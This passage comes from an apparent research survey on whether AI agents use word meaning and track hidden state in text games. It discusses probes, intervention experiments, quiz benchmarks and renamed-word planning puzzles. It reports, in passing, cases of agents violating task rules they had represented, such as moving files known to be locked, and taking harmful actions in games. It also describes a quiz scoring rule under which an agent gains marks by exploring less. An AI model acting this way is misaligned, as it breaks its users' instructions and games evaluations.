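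The list also requires more than grounding. A system whose concepts were grounded but very different from human ones could meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's criteria and still fetch the wrong object. Each item concerns something people can do, so researchers can test for it without first deciding whether a program could ever have a mind.

### What evidence could change

Evidence has already weakened one part of the sceptical case. Bender and Koller expected their octopus to fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult, but language models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Pavlick argues that the dispute over grounding is also ultimately empirical, and that studying models' representations will do more to settle it than thought experiments alone. Researchers can examine whether a model's concepts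 relate to one another as people's do, and whether the model relies on those relations when it acts.

Good scores alone won't settle these questions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that tests designed for people rest on the assumption that whoever passes them does so as people do. GPT-3 matched nine-year-old children on stories that test whether someone can recognise another person's false belief, but did much worse when a researcher made small changes to the stories. Millière and Buckner recommend that researchers also alter a network's internal states and see whether its behaviour changes.

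No experiment on behaviour could change Searle's mind, because he grants that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees, and said that his own German was poor, but he held that the computer understood nothing. Behaviour alone also can't settle whether meaning requires reference, but examples such as the glass postage stamp can give someone a reason to change their mind.

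Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "understanding", which Millière and Buckner call an ill-defined thing to test for. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Those who agreed and those who didn't may have had different senses in mind. Two people could accept everything Kim and colleagues measured and still disagree about whether the trained agents understand the word "novel". Further tests wouldn't help them until they had said what they meant by "understand".

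## How people use meaning when they play

Lake and Murphy list what people can do with words, but not how much those abilities help in a game. Yao and colleagues expected people to find hashed games unplayable, but did not test this with human players. No later experiment seems to have done so either. The most direct evidence on how removing a game's meanings affects human play comes from a video game with no text.

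### A video game without familiar objects

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small browser game in which a figure climbs ladders and jumps between platforms. The figure must collect a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers drew several versions of the game with the same layout, rules and shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 people online for each version and asked them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. Nobody could play twice.

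One version replaced every object and ladder with a plain coloured block. Another swapped the pictures so that they suggested the wrong things. The pink creature became coins, the spikes became ice creams and the ladders became fire, while the key and the door looked like spikes and enemies. The table gives averages for these and four other versions.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
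|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks for objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Swapped pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Background patterns that disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these clues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

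With plain blocks, people took more than twice as long as in the original game and died more than three times as often. The order in which they visited objects suggests that they had been using the pictures to work out the goal as well as to avoid danger. In the original, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did.

However, other kinds of knowledge mattered more than recognising objects. People did even worse when decoys hid which blocks were objects, or when they couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. A player who has climbed one oddly patterned ladder can use the pattern to find the next, but only if the patterns match. HASH removes a similar clue from text.

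To check that the redrawn games weren't just visually harder, Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent that received extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict. The main game was too hard for the agent, so they used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. In a first comparison, 40 people finished the ordinary version with about 3,000 key presses on average, and another 40 needed 6,500 when the pictures had no familiar meaning. The agent took about 4 million actions in both versions.

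In further versions of the smaller game, removing the objects' meanings, hiding which things were objects or disguising the platforms also made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its type of neural network detects the same pattern anywhere on the screen. The action counts are averages over only the runs in which the agent succeeded, but they suggest that people slowed down because they could no longer use helpful knowledge that the agent never had.

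### Why misleading pictures are worse than blank ones

Players took 1.8 minutes longer with swapped pictures than with plain blocks, although neither version gave them any correct information about the objects. Someone who sees a coin expects something good and needs several bad experiences to change their mind, whereas a plain block creates no strong expectation to overcome.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a player dies near an object but isn't sure what caused the death, and that such a death is three times as likely if the object is harmful. Each death then triples the odds that the object is harmful. If the player first thought a plain block was equally likely to be harmful or safe, one death raises the probability of harm from 50% to 75%. If they gave a coin only a 5% chance of being harmful, one death raises it to 14%, a second to 32%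 and a third to 59%, so it takes three deaths for them to think the coin is more likely harmful than safe.

Misleading pictures can also stop people from gathering evidence. A player who sees the key disguised as spikes will probably avoid it, and so won't discover that it is safe. This may be why swapping the pictures raised the average time by 42% compared with plain blocks, but the number of deaths by only 23%.

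Even accurate pictures can narrow a player's search. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in apparently empty space and put a princess in plain view. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Using meaning therefore doesn't always raise a player's score, so a test that measures only whether scores rise could fail to detect that a player is using meaning.

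### What carries over to text

Some of this knowledge doesn't depend on pictures. A person who knows that keys open doors can use that fact whether they see a key or read the word "key", so removing or swapping words should do similar kinds of harm. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine named elements, beginning with water, fire, earth and air, to make new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work, about one in 75, so knowing what the names mean should help. The study used data from 29,493 players, but the game had no version with meaningless names for comparison.

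The size of the effect may be different in text games, because players can think for as long as they like and don't have to time jumps as they do in a platform game. Pictures also have no grammar, so the experiment can't show how people use a sentence such as "the door is locked from the other side".

Hashing a text game would also remove more information than the plain blocks did in the video game. With blocks, players could still see where the figure was, how it moved and when it died, and they could recognise the same kind of object in a new place. In a hashed game, even the message reporting the player's death would be an unfamiliar code. The closest text equivalent to the blocks is the word-for-word code that turns "lantern" into "blicket".

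The version of the video game without any of the visual clues is closer to what HASH faces. People took about 20 minutes to finish it, and so many were giving up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve it only by memorising it, which is how HASH plays.

People have much less time to memorise than agents do. A person taking five seconds per command would need about 139 hours to play the 100,000 steps that DRRN and HASH had for each game. But people may need far fewer attempts, because they can keep notes and test ideas deliberately.

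Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, provide some evidence that they can. The researchers made 70 games in which the player sees a short string, usually of letters, numbers and punctuation, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one, carrying a "~" to a barrier lets the player build a bridge three times as long. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt, though some attempts took more than an hour. Players could see the full history of their moves and were encouraged to use pen and paper.

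The players came partly from puzzle-solving communities, so the result doesn't show how well most people would do. Players can also often see which symbol in a string has moved or changed, and hashing would destroy that structure. Even so, "unplayable" is probably too strong for a short hashed game such as *Pentari*, whose solution takes 34 commands. A patient person with a valid-action list and a notebook might well finish it. Yao and colleagues' guess is much more plausible for a game as long as *Zork I*.

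*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) came close to comparing how people play with and without familiar words. In its text game, players read accounts of earlier adventures to infer, for example, which weapon will defeat a guardian. One version uses ordinary names, and another uses nonsense names such as "krev_A". But the paper compares the two versions only for language models. Seven people also played, too few for firm conclusions, and the paper doesn't report their results separately by version.

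### People and language models in unfamiliar text games

A larger study, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), compares people with recent agents in text games where familiar knowledge is of limited use. Its 20 games have hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. Players choose from a list of valid actions and play each game five times, except the five hardest, which they play ten times.

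In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same, so repeating the same choices won't work for long. In *Poisoner*, for example, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes. An agent based on GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the king sometimes rejected it. An agent based on Kimi K3 compared the dishes he had accepted and realised that sourness made no difference. This could help with a new menu because it concerned the dishes' flavour rather than their position.

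Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI tools or code. In the table, a score of 100 is roughly the best known or estimated result for a game. The peak is the highest score over all attempts, and the gain is the difference in score between the last few attempts and the first few. The five hardest games count for half of each average. The language models ran in OpenCode, a program that lets a model use files and run code, except where the table names Claude Code.

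| Player | Peak | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top three humans in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

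The best humans had higher peak scores than any agent, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had higher mean scores. The humans' lead in peak scores depends heavily on how Li and colleagues selected them. For each game, they picked the player with the highest peak, so the "best human" can be a different person in each of the 20 games. An agent's peak score is the average of the peaks from three independent runs. If an agent's runs peak at 40, 60 and 80, its score is 60, whereas the best human score among three people with those peaks would be 80.

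The best of about 25 players would probably score well above the average even if all were equally able. If their peak scores varied only by luck and followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be about two standard deviations above the average, so a standard deviation of 21 points would produce the whole gap between the average of 43.6 and the highest of 84.3. Differences in skill and effort presumably explain some of the real gap too. But the human lead over Opus 5.5 disappears once the second- and third-best players are counted, and the average participant's peak was lower than that of all but one of the 31 agent set-ups in the study.

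The mean of 53.5 comes from people chosen for their single highest score, who may not have been the most consistent players. Choosing people by their mean would give a figure at least as high, and possibly much higher. The comparison with Opus 5.5's mean of 61.0 shows that the agent scored far higher on average than a typical participant, but not that it was more consistent than the most consistent person.

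Li and colleagues suggest that people's best results were good because they explored more. To measure this, they compared the order of actions in consecutive attempts at games that stayed the same, using the formula 2M / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of actions in the two attempts and M is the number that match in order. Two attempts of ten actions each, with six matching, score 12/20, or 0.6. The average was 0.54 for the top three humans and 0.66 for agents based on Claude Opus 5, so the people repeated themselves less.

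People also seemed to recover better from setbacks. After a drop in score, they reached a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. This evidence is weaker, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and choosing people for their high peak scores favours those who set new records. Some of the agents also had no memory of earlier attempts, and the comparison didn't include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

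The difference is clearer in individual games. In *GemForge*, where players combine ingredients to make gems, the best human reached 99.9 on the fourth attempt, while Opus 5.5's average peak was 50.1. In one run, the older Opus 5 wrote a rule against combining a class of gems after a single failure, then kept repeating a plan worth little more than half the possible points. In *Model Auditor*, where players test a machine to predict its outputs, the pattern was reversed. Agents wrote programs to find the hidden rule, while the two people with the highest peaks almost stopped testing in later attempts.

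### A testable profile

These results suggest three signs that a player uses meaning as people do. The first is quick early learning, because familiar words or pictures narrow down what is worth trying. The first score can still be low. The eight people He and colleagues tested on *Machine of Death* did badly at first, but *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018) notes that people learned its games in a few tries, while the agents needed at least thousands of iterations.

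The second sign is that misleading words make people play worse, as swapped pictures did in a video game. The third is that people recover through feedback. In the video game with disguised platforms, people were slow until they had worked out which patterns they could stand on or climb, and then progressed quickly. In Learn2Play Bench, participants gained 10.4 points on average between early and late attempts. But its games had no versions with more helpful words, so the low early scores don't measure how much harm misleading words did.

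A single experiment could test all three signs in people and in agents. It would use one unfamiliar text game in three versions: with ordinary words, with a consistent nonsense word for each ordinary one, and with familiar words swapped so that they suggest the wrong things. If S(n) is the average score on attempt n, the human profile predicts that in early attempts

S(n, ordinary) > S(n, nonsense) > S(n, swapped)

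and that the gaps shrink as n grows. A fourth version, with a code for each whole text, would finally test Yao and colleagues' guess about people.

DRRN, which starts with no knowledge of English, should score about the same in the first three versions at every stage. A pretrained agent that did well with ordinary words but never recovered from swapped ones would be using meaning without learning from feedback as people do. If, unlike people, it scored as well with swapped words as with ordinary ones, it might be ignoring meaning or correcting its expectations very quickly. The nonsense version would help distinguish these two explanations, since only an agent that uses familiar meanings should start faster with ordinary words than with nonsense.

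## Whether an agent's internal states track the game world

To track the game world, an agent has to record facts that the text only implies and update them as the game goes on. For example, it has to record that a chest is empty once the player has taken the key from it. An agent could record these facts without acting on them, so researchers look for them in its internal vectors.

### Reading facts from vectors

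The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one kind of fact from a model's internal representations. A researcher runs the model on many game transcripts without changing its weights and saves these representations. The game program's records provide the correct answers, such as whether the chest is open at a given point. The researcher trains the probe on some of the transcripts and tests it on the rest.

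A probe can succeed even when an agent's internal states don't track the game world. HASH gives each text a random code, but a probe could still memorise which codes go with an open trap door. It would fail on texts it hadn't seen, so a good test uses new games. A probe may also pick up a fact from the wording alone. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) checked for this in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a simulated file system that language models controlled by typing commands. For one model, Qwen3-8B, probes identified which files were locked with 79% accuracy, averaged over locked and unlocked files. A classifier given only weighted word counts from the same text reached 77%, so the model's vectors added little information beyond the wording.

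A model may not act on a fact even when it has that fact available. In the file system, the task was to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B about files whose locks hadn't changed since the text last described them. Given a locked and an unlocked file, it rated "locked" as more likely for the locked one 99% of the time. Yet when it acted without first reasoning in writing, 23% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. In 106 of the 112 violations involving log files, the text had described the file as locked and its lock hadn't changed since.

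For this reason, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats probes mainly as evidence that information is present, and interventions as evidence that a model uses it. In an intervention, the researcher alters the vectors and checks whether behaviour changes to match. If an agent stops trying to unlock a door after the researcher changes its vectors to represent the door as open, it was relying on that representation.

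### Chests and beakers in models trained on text

Li, Nye and Andreas used both methods in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, on TextWorld transcripts to predict the next command and the game's reply. They also fine-tuned the models on Alchemy, a collection of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. The models read what each beaker held at the start, followed by some instructions, and predicted the next instruction.

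The TextWorld probe judges statements such as "the chest is open". The model turns the statement into a vector p. The researchers also average the model's vectors for every mention of the chest in the transcript, which gives a second vector, e. The probe then computes

score = pᵀWe + b

for each of three answers, "true", "false" and "unknown", and picks the answer with the highest score. "Unknown" is necessary because the player may not have found the chest yet. The probe learns only W and b, which differ for each answer. A function this simple can't do much reasoning of its own, so the model must already have done most of the work.

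The table shows how often the probe got every fact right about a single object (or pair of objects), and about the whole situation.

| Source of the answers | TextWorld, each object | TextWorld, whole situation | Alchemy, each beaker | Alchemy, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 96.9% | 53.8% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 95.2% | 48.7% | 75.0% | 7.6% |
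| T5, pretrained only | 94.3% | 38.9% | 74.1% | 4.3% |
| Network trained only on the transcripts | 81.2% | 14.4% | 62.8% | 1.5% |
| Network with random weights | 74.5% | 11.3% | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Guessing each object's commonest state | 81.8% | 1.8% | 32.4% | 0% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 74.1% | 9.7% | 62.7% | 0% |

T5's 96.9% accuracy on single TextWorld objects is less impressive given that guessing the most common state already gives 81.8%. Getting the whole situation right is a stricter test. If a game had 20 objects and errors were independent, 96.9% accuracy on each would get everything right only about 53% of the time. T5's 53.8% on this test is much better evidence that its vectors track events in the game, because neither of the two simple guesses gets the whole situation right even 10% of the time.

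Most of this tracking comes from pretraining. Without any training on TextWorld transcripts, pretrained T5 did far better than a network trained only on those transcripts. In Alchemy, a network trained only on the transcripts represented individual beakers no better than a network with random weights.

The models tracked changes less well than they retained starting conditions. With BART, the probe was wrong about 13% of the beakers that kept their original contents and 45% of those whose contents had changed. Assuming no changes would have given the wrong answer for every beaker in the second group, so BART was tracking many of the changes. The probe may have missed some of the information in BART's internal states. A full decoder trained to write out the contents of all seven beakers was completely right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the probe. The decoder scored 0% when the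 encoder had random weights.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used TextWorld to look for similar facts in a much larger model, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, without training a probe. They inserted an object's vector into a new prompt and asked the model to choose between two possible states of the object. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, and more often with vectors from later layers. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the lower figure is weak evidence.

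### Emptying a beaker by editing its vectors

To test whether the models used these representations, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of Alchemy texts that began with the same beakers. One text ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. The researchers took the model's vectors for the first text and replaced those describing the second beaker with the matching vectors from the other text, creating a combination that no real text had produced. If the vectors track the beakers' contents, the model should now treat both beakers as empty and stop producing instructions to drain, pour from or mix either.

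With the mixture, 75% of T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%. The edit was also fairly selective, since 87% of T5's instructions with the mixture were still consistent with the first beaker being empty, only slightly fewer than the 93% before the edit.

This is good evidence that the models used the information to continue a text. It covers only one simple fact, whether a beaker is empty, and the texts in this test were computer-generated. The experiment also does not show whether the models' mistakes came from errors in what they represented or in how they used it.

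### The missing test of reward-trained agents

BART and T5 learned to predict text rather than to win points. To predict text well, a model has to take into account that a chest is empty, because a sensible continuation won't have anyone take an apple out of it. Training with the temporal-difference loss encourages an agent to record this only if the chest affects the score. DRRN's encoder also starts from random weights, without the pretraining that contributed most to T5's results. We therefore can't assume that DRRN has representations like those of BART and T5.

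Narasimhan and colleagues claimed in 2015 that their agent, trained only on the game's reward, had learned vectors that capture the semantics of game states. It outscored agents that represented text by counting words or word pairs. But HASH has since scored well without semantics, so high scores can't establish the claim. No one seems to have probed DRRN or a similar agent for facts about a text game's hidden state, or edited the agent's representation of those facts to see whether its next command changed.

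The closest probing study of a reward-trained agent is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used linear probes to read an agent's plans from its internal state in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These plans included which squares the agent would step on and which way it would push the boxes. As a control, the researchers trained other probes on the board alone. However, Sokoban has no text, and the study tested for the agent's future moves rather than for facts it had to remember.

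Other studies have probed language models that were acting in games but had not trained on those games' rewards. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, placed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a maze drawn with text characters, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. This accuracy is less surprising because the prompt showed the whole maze and whether the model had the key. The probes predicted the model's exact position only 35% of the time, but were within one square 96% of the time.

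In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Okcu and colleagues also tried to change its choices by editing its vectors. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. These edits targeted the choice of action, not the door or the key, and other edits might have worked. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model used what it represented about the maze.

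### Whether better knowledge of the world improves play

If tracking the world helps an agent earn reward, models with better representations should gain more from reward training. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, found this in models that solve Rubik's Cubes. They varied how much each model practised predicting the colours on a cube after a series of moves, then trained the models on example solutions and finally on reward. Reward training tended to help more when a probe could read the colours more accurately beforehand. Over 41 models, the correlation was 0.80 for a small cube and 0.35 for a standard one. It rose to 0.94 and 0.84 without the models that had the least accurate probes, some of which were too weak for reward training to improve.

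A cube model has to write out its whole solution without seeing the cube again, so it needs an internal record of the colours. A text-game agent gets a new description after every command, so it may need a less complete record. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, provide evidence for this from ALFWorld. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for predicting the next observation. In a second training version, the target was a real observation from a different moment, so the reward encouraged false predictions. In a third, a simulated coin flip decided the reward. The table shows the results for agents given a list of valid actions.

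| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| For matching the true next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| For matching a false one | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The agent rewarded for false predictions was much worse at predicting than the untrained model, yet it completed three times as many tasks. Without the list, it completed 14.5% of tasks, compared with 9.0% for the agent rewarded for true predictions. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the agents repeating themselves less. With the list, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps repeating the same cycles, while the three trained agents spent 2% to 3%.

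These predictions were written answers, so they may not reflect everything the agent represented. Training could have led it to write false predictions while its vectors still encoded the likely outcome. Probing those vectors would help determine whether this happened.

### Quizzing agents about the games they have played

A more direct way to compare success with knowledge is to let an agent play and then ask it about the game. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, using a method they call Task2Quiz. They built 30 TextWorld environments with between 3 and 20 rooms, and chose 224 tasks that would take an agent through as much of each environment as possible. After the tasks, the agent answered questions about where things were, how rooms connected, which direction led where, which key fitted which lock, and whether things were open or locked.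 Software generated the 1,967 questions and marked the answers using the game's own records.

The table shows the results for agents that kept their full history of play, with quiz scores by type of question.

| Model | Tasks completed | Whole quiz | Location | Connection | Direction | Keys | Open or locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75% | 50.23% | 62.52% | 51.66% | 45.68% | 43.53% | 35.93% |
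| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84% | 54.25% | 68.41% | 59.48% | 53.09% | 49.41% | 27.58% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16% | 52.41% | 62.85% | 56.40% | 53.33% | 38.24% | 35.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38% | 58.55% | 63.38% | 69.87% | 58.90% | 44.30% | 43.65% |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but did worse on the quiz. Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment. But the way they mark the quiz makes it hard to say which model knew more.

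Each question has prerequisites. For example, an agent can be expected to know that the apple is in the kitchen only if it has been to the kitchen. If it hasn't, the correct answer becomes "non-answerable", and the agent gets a mark for saying so. This avoids penalising an agent for facts it had no chance to learn, and recognising the limits of one's knowledge is a real ability. But it also means that an agent can earn marks by exploring less. Let c be the share of questions that the agent's exploration made answerable, a its accuracy on those, and u its accuracy on the rest. Its quiz score is then

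c × a + (1 − c) × u

If u is larger than a, every additional room the agent explores tends to lower its score. Suppose two agents both get 50% of answerable questions right and correctly recognise 70% of unanswerable ones. The first explores enough to make 80 of 100 questions answerable, and the second only 30. The first scores 40 + 14 = 54, and the second scores 15 + 49 = 64, although it gets only 15 answerable questions right and the first gets 40. In the extreme case, an agent that never left the first room and answered "non-answerable" to everything would lose marks only on questions whose answers it could have learned there.

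This seems to have affected the results. Liu, Yuan and colleagues report that models often earned marks on direction and connection questions by answering "non-answerable", because they hadn't visited the relevant rooms. Qwen3-32B had its largest leads over GPT-5.1 on these two question types, at 13 and 18 percentage points. On location and key questions, the two models were within a point of each other. A version of Qwen3-32B with an added memory system got the highest quiz score in the study, 60.29%, but completed only 18.30% of its tasks. The total scores therefore don't show that Qwen3-32B knew more about its world than GPT-5.1 did. To compare that, we would need the number of facts each model got right, which is c × a multiplied by the number of questions.

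GPT-5.1's low score is still informative. The model had particular trouble identifying whether things were open or locked, which an agent often discovers only by trying to open them. The shortest solutions averaged between four and six commands, so an agent could complete many tasks without learning such details. The quiz is weaker evidence of whether agents track changes, because its prompt is about the game's starting state.

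An agent's quiz answers may also depend on different information than its actions do. Mouseli and Moayedi took pairs of file-system histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and copied vectors from one history into the other. The answer to "is this file locked?" depended mostly on vectors at the words of the question, while the tendency to move the file depended much more on vectors from the earlier history. An agent could therefore answer a question correctly and still act as if the answer were false.

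### What success at a task implies

There is a mathematical argument that sufficiently broad success does require knowledge of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. The agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that someone who knew only what the agent would do for each goal could work out the probability P that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

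√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose a bridge holds 90% of the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, its choices reveal the bridge's reliability to within 0.14. With 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.045. An agent that performs this well must in some sense have learned how its world works, however it was trained.

The theorem doesn't apply to DRRN or HASH, which pursue only one goal, scoring points in the game. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. In most text games, much of the state is hidden, and a player who dies or destroys an object may be unable to return to an earlier state. Even where the theorem holds, it concerns what someone could infer from the agent's choices, not whether any part of the network stores a map or a list of facts.

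Completing one task therefore shows only that the agent could choose a series of commands that worked, which it may have memorised. Completing many different tasks in unfamiliar worlds is better evidence of knowledge, because memorised commands would soon fail. Failing a task does not prove that the agent lacks the relevant knowledge, since Qwen3-8B moved files that it could correctly identify as locked. To find out whether an agent that fetches a key in five commands knows that the pantry is locked, researchers can probe for that fact or set a task that depends on it.

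## How language-model agents fare when familiar words are changed

A language model has already learned words like "lantern" before it plays a text game. Researchers can therefore change the words in a task, keep the rules the same and see whether the model does worse. Judging the result also requires knowing how well such models do with the ordinary wording, and in 2025 they were still far from good at text games.

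### Games in their original wording

In TextQuests, Phan and colleagues let each model enter up to 500 commands per game, see the full record of its play so far, and return to any earlier point. In a second run they added Infocom's official hint booklets, which give graded, often cryptic hints rather than a list of commands. Progress is the share of the researchers' checkpoints that a model passed. The harm score is the total severity of the model's harmful actions, as labelled in an earlier project.

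| Model | Progress, no hints | Progress, with hints | Harm, no hints | Harm, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 15.4 | 23.0 |

Models that make similar progress can do different amounts of harm. Without hints, o3 and Grok 4 made about the same progress, but Grok 4's harm score was more than 60% higher. Most models did more harm with hints, perhaps because a model that gets further has more opportunities to do harm. Each figure comes from one run per game, so small differences mean little.

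Many of the failures Phan and colleagues describe involve memory more than the meaning of words. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models could not get back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own record.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested some of them on *Zork I*, again with a limit of 500 commands. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of the 350 points, and the average was below 35. DRRN's averages were similar, at 32.6 and 39.4, but it had a list of valid actions and at least 100,000 commands of practice. The chatbots had neither, and a run ended if the player died.

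Neither adding instructions from the game's original manual nor letting the models think longer made a visible difference. With five runs per setting, only a large effect would have shown up. Gerrits also found that ChatGPT sometimes went back to the mailbox it had already emptied and tried to open it again. Without human players for comparison, it is hard to say how poor these scores are.

### Recalling a solution

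These games are about forty years old, and players published complete walkthroughs long ago. A model that has read one could type "move rug" in the living room because that is the next line of the walkthrough. It would be using the room's description as a marker, much as HASH does, except that people, not the model, found the right commands by trial and error. We therefore can't tell from a high score on *Zork I* whether a model understood the game or remembered it.

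A low score doesn't rule out recall either. Gerrits thinks the poor results suggest that the models had seen little or nothing of the solutions, but one example in the same study points to partial recall. Claude wrote in its reasoning that the maze in *Zork I* has a specific solution, then proposed dropping objects to mark its way, which would be unnecessary if it knew the route. The model may have known some facts about the game and not others, and its score doesn't show which facts it had to work out.

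The hint booklets in TextQuests raised GPT-5's progress from 37.8% to 70.0%. This is some evidence that it had not fully memorized the solutions, since hints are unlikely to have helped so much if it had. But hints can also help a model recall what it has memorized, so the gain may reflect both reasoning and recall.

A renaming test makes recall less useful. If "rug" is replaced with another word throughout, the remembered command no longer works, and the model has to rely on the rules or on the pattern of the situation. Most renaming tests use planning puzzles instead of text games.

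### Blocks that crave each other

Blocksworld is a classic puzzle about stacking blocks with a hand that can hold one block at a time. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues introduced a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names of all the actions and relations with unrelated English words. The table shows the same short problem in both versions, using an example from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026).

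| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A | C craves A |
| | A and B are on the table | planet A, planet B |
| | B and C are clear | province B, province C |
| | the hand is empty | harmony |
| Goal | A is on C, and B is on A | A craves C, and B craves A |
| Step 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| Step 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| Step 3 | pick up A | attack A |
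| Step 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C |
| Step 5 | pick up B | attack B |
| Step 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A |

The prompt states the rules for each action. To "attack" A, for example, the facts "province A", "planet A" and "harmony" must all be true, and afterwards all three are false and "pain A" is true. A person could work out that "pain" means "in the hand", translate the rest and solve the puzzle as usual, or could apply the rules as written without translating anything.

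Kharlapenko and colleagues gave several models 300 four-block puzzles, each in an ordinary and a disguised version. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length in writing before it answers, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the disguised ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 18%, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 40% to 2%. QwQ-32B wrote an average of about 16,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering the disguised puzzles, compared with 3,600 for the ordinary ones.

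However, the two prompts differ in more than their vocabulary. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, saying, for example, that your hand becomes empty once you put down a block. The disguised prompt lists the facts that must be true before and after each action. Some of the drop may come from this more formal style.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, avoided this problem. They wrote 40 Blocksworld problems in a formal planning language and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones, changing nothing else. Qwen2.5, an older model with 72 billion parameters, solved 27 problems (67.5%) with the original names, 19 (47.5%) when half were meaningless and 16 (40.0%) when all were. Only the overall decline is informative, because the sample is small and the model did slightly worse with three quarters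 of the names replaced than with all of them. As more names were replaced, the model proposed more actions that were badly formed or that the rules didn't allow, but it never refused to answer.

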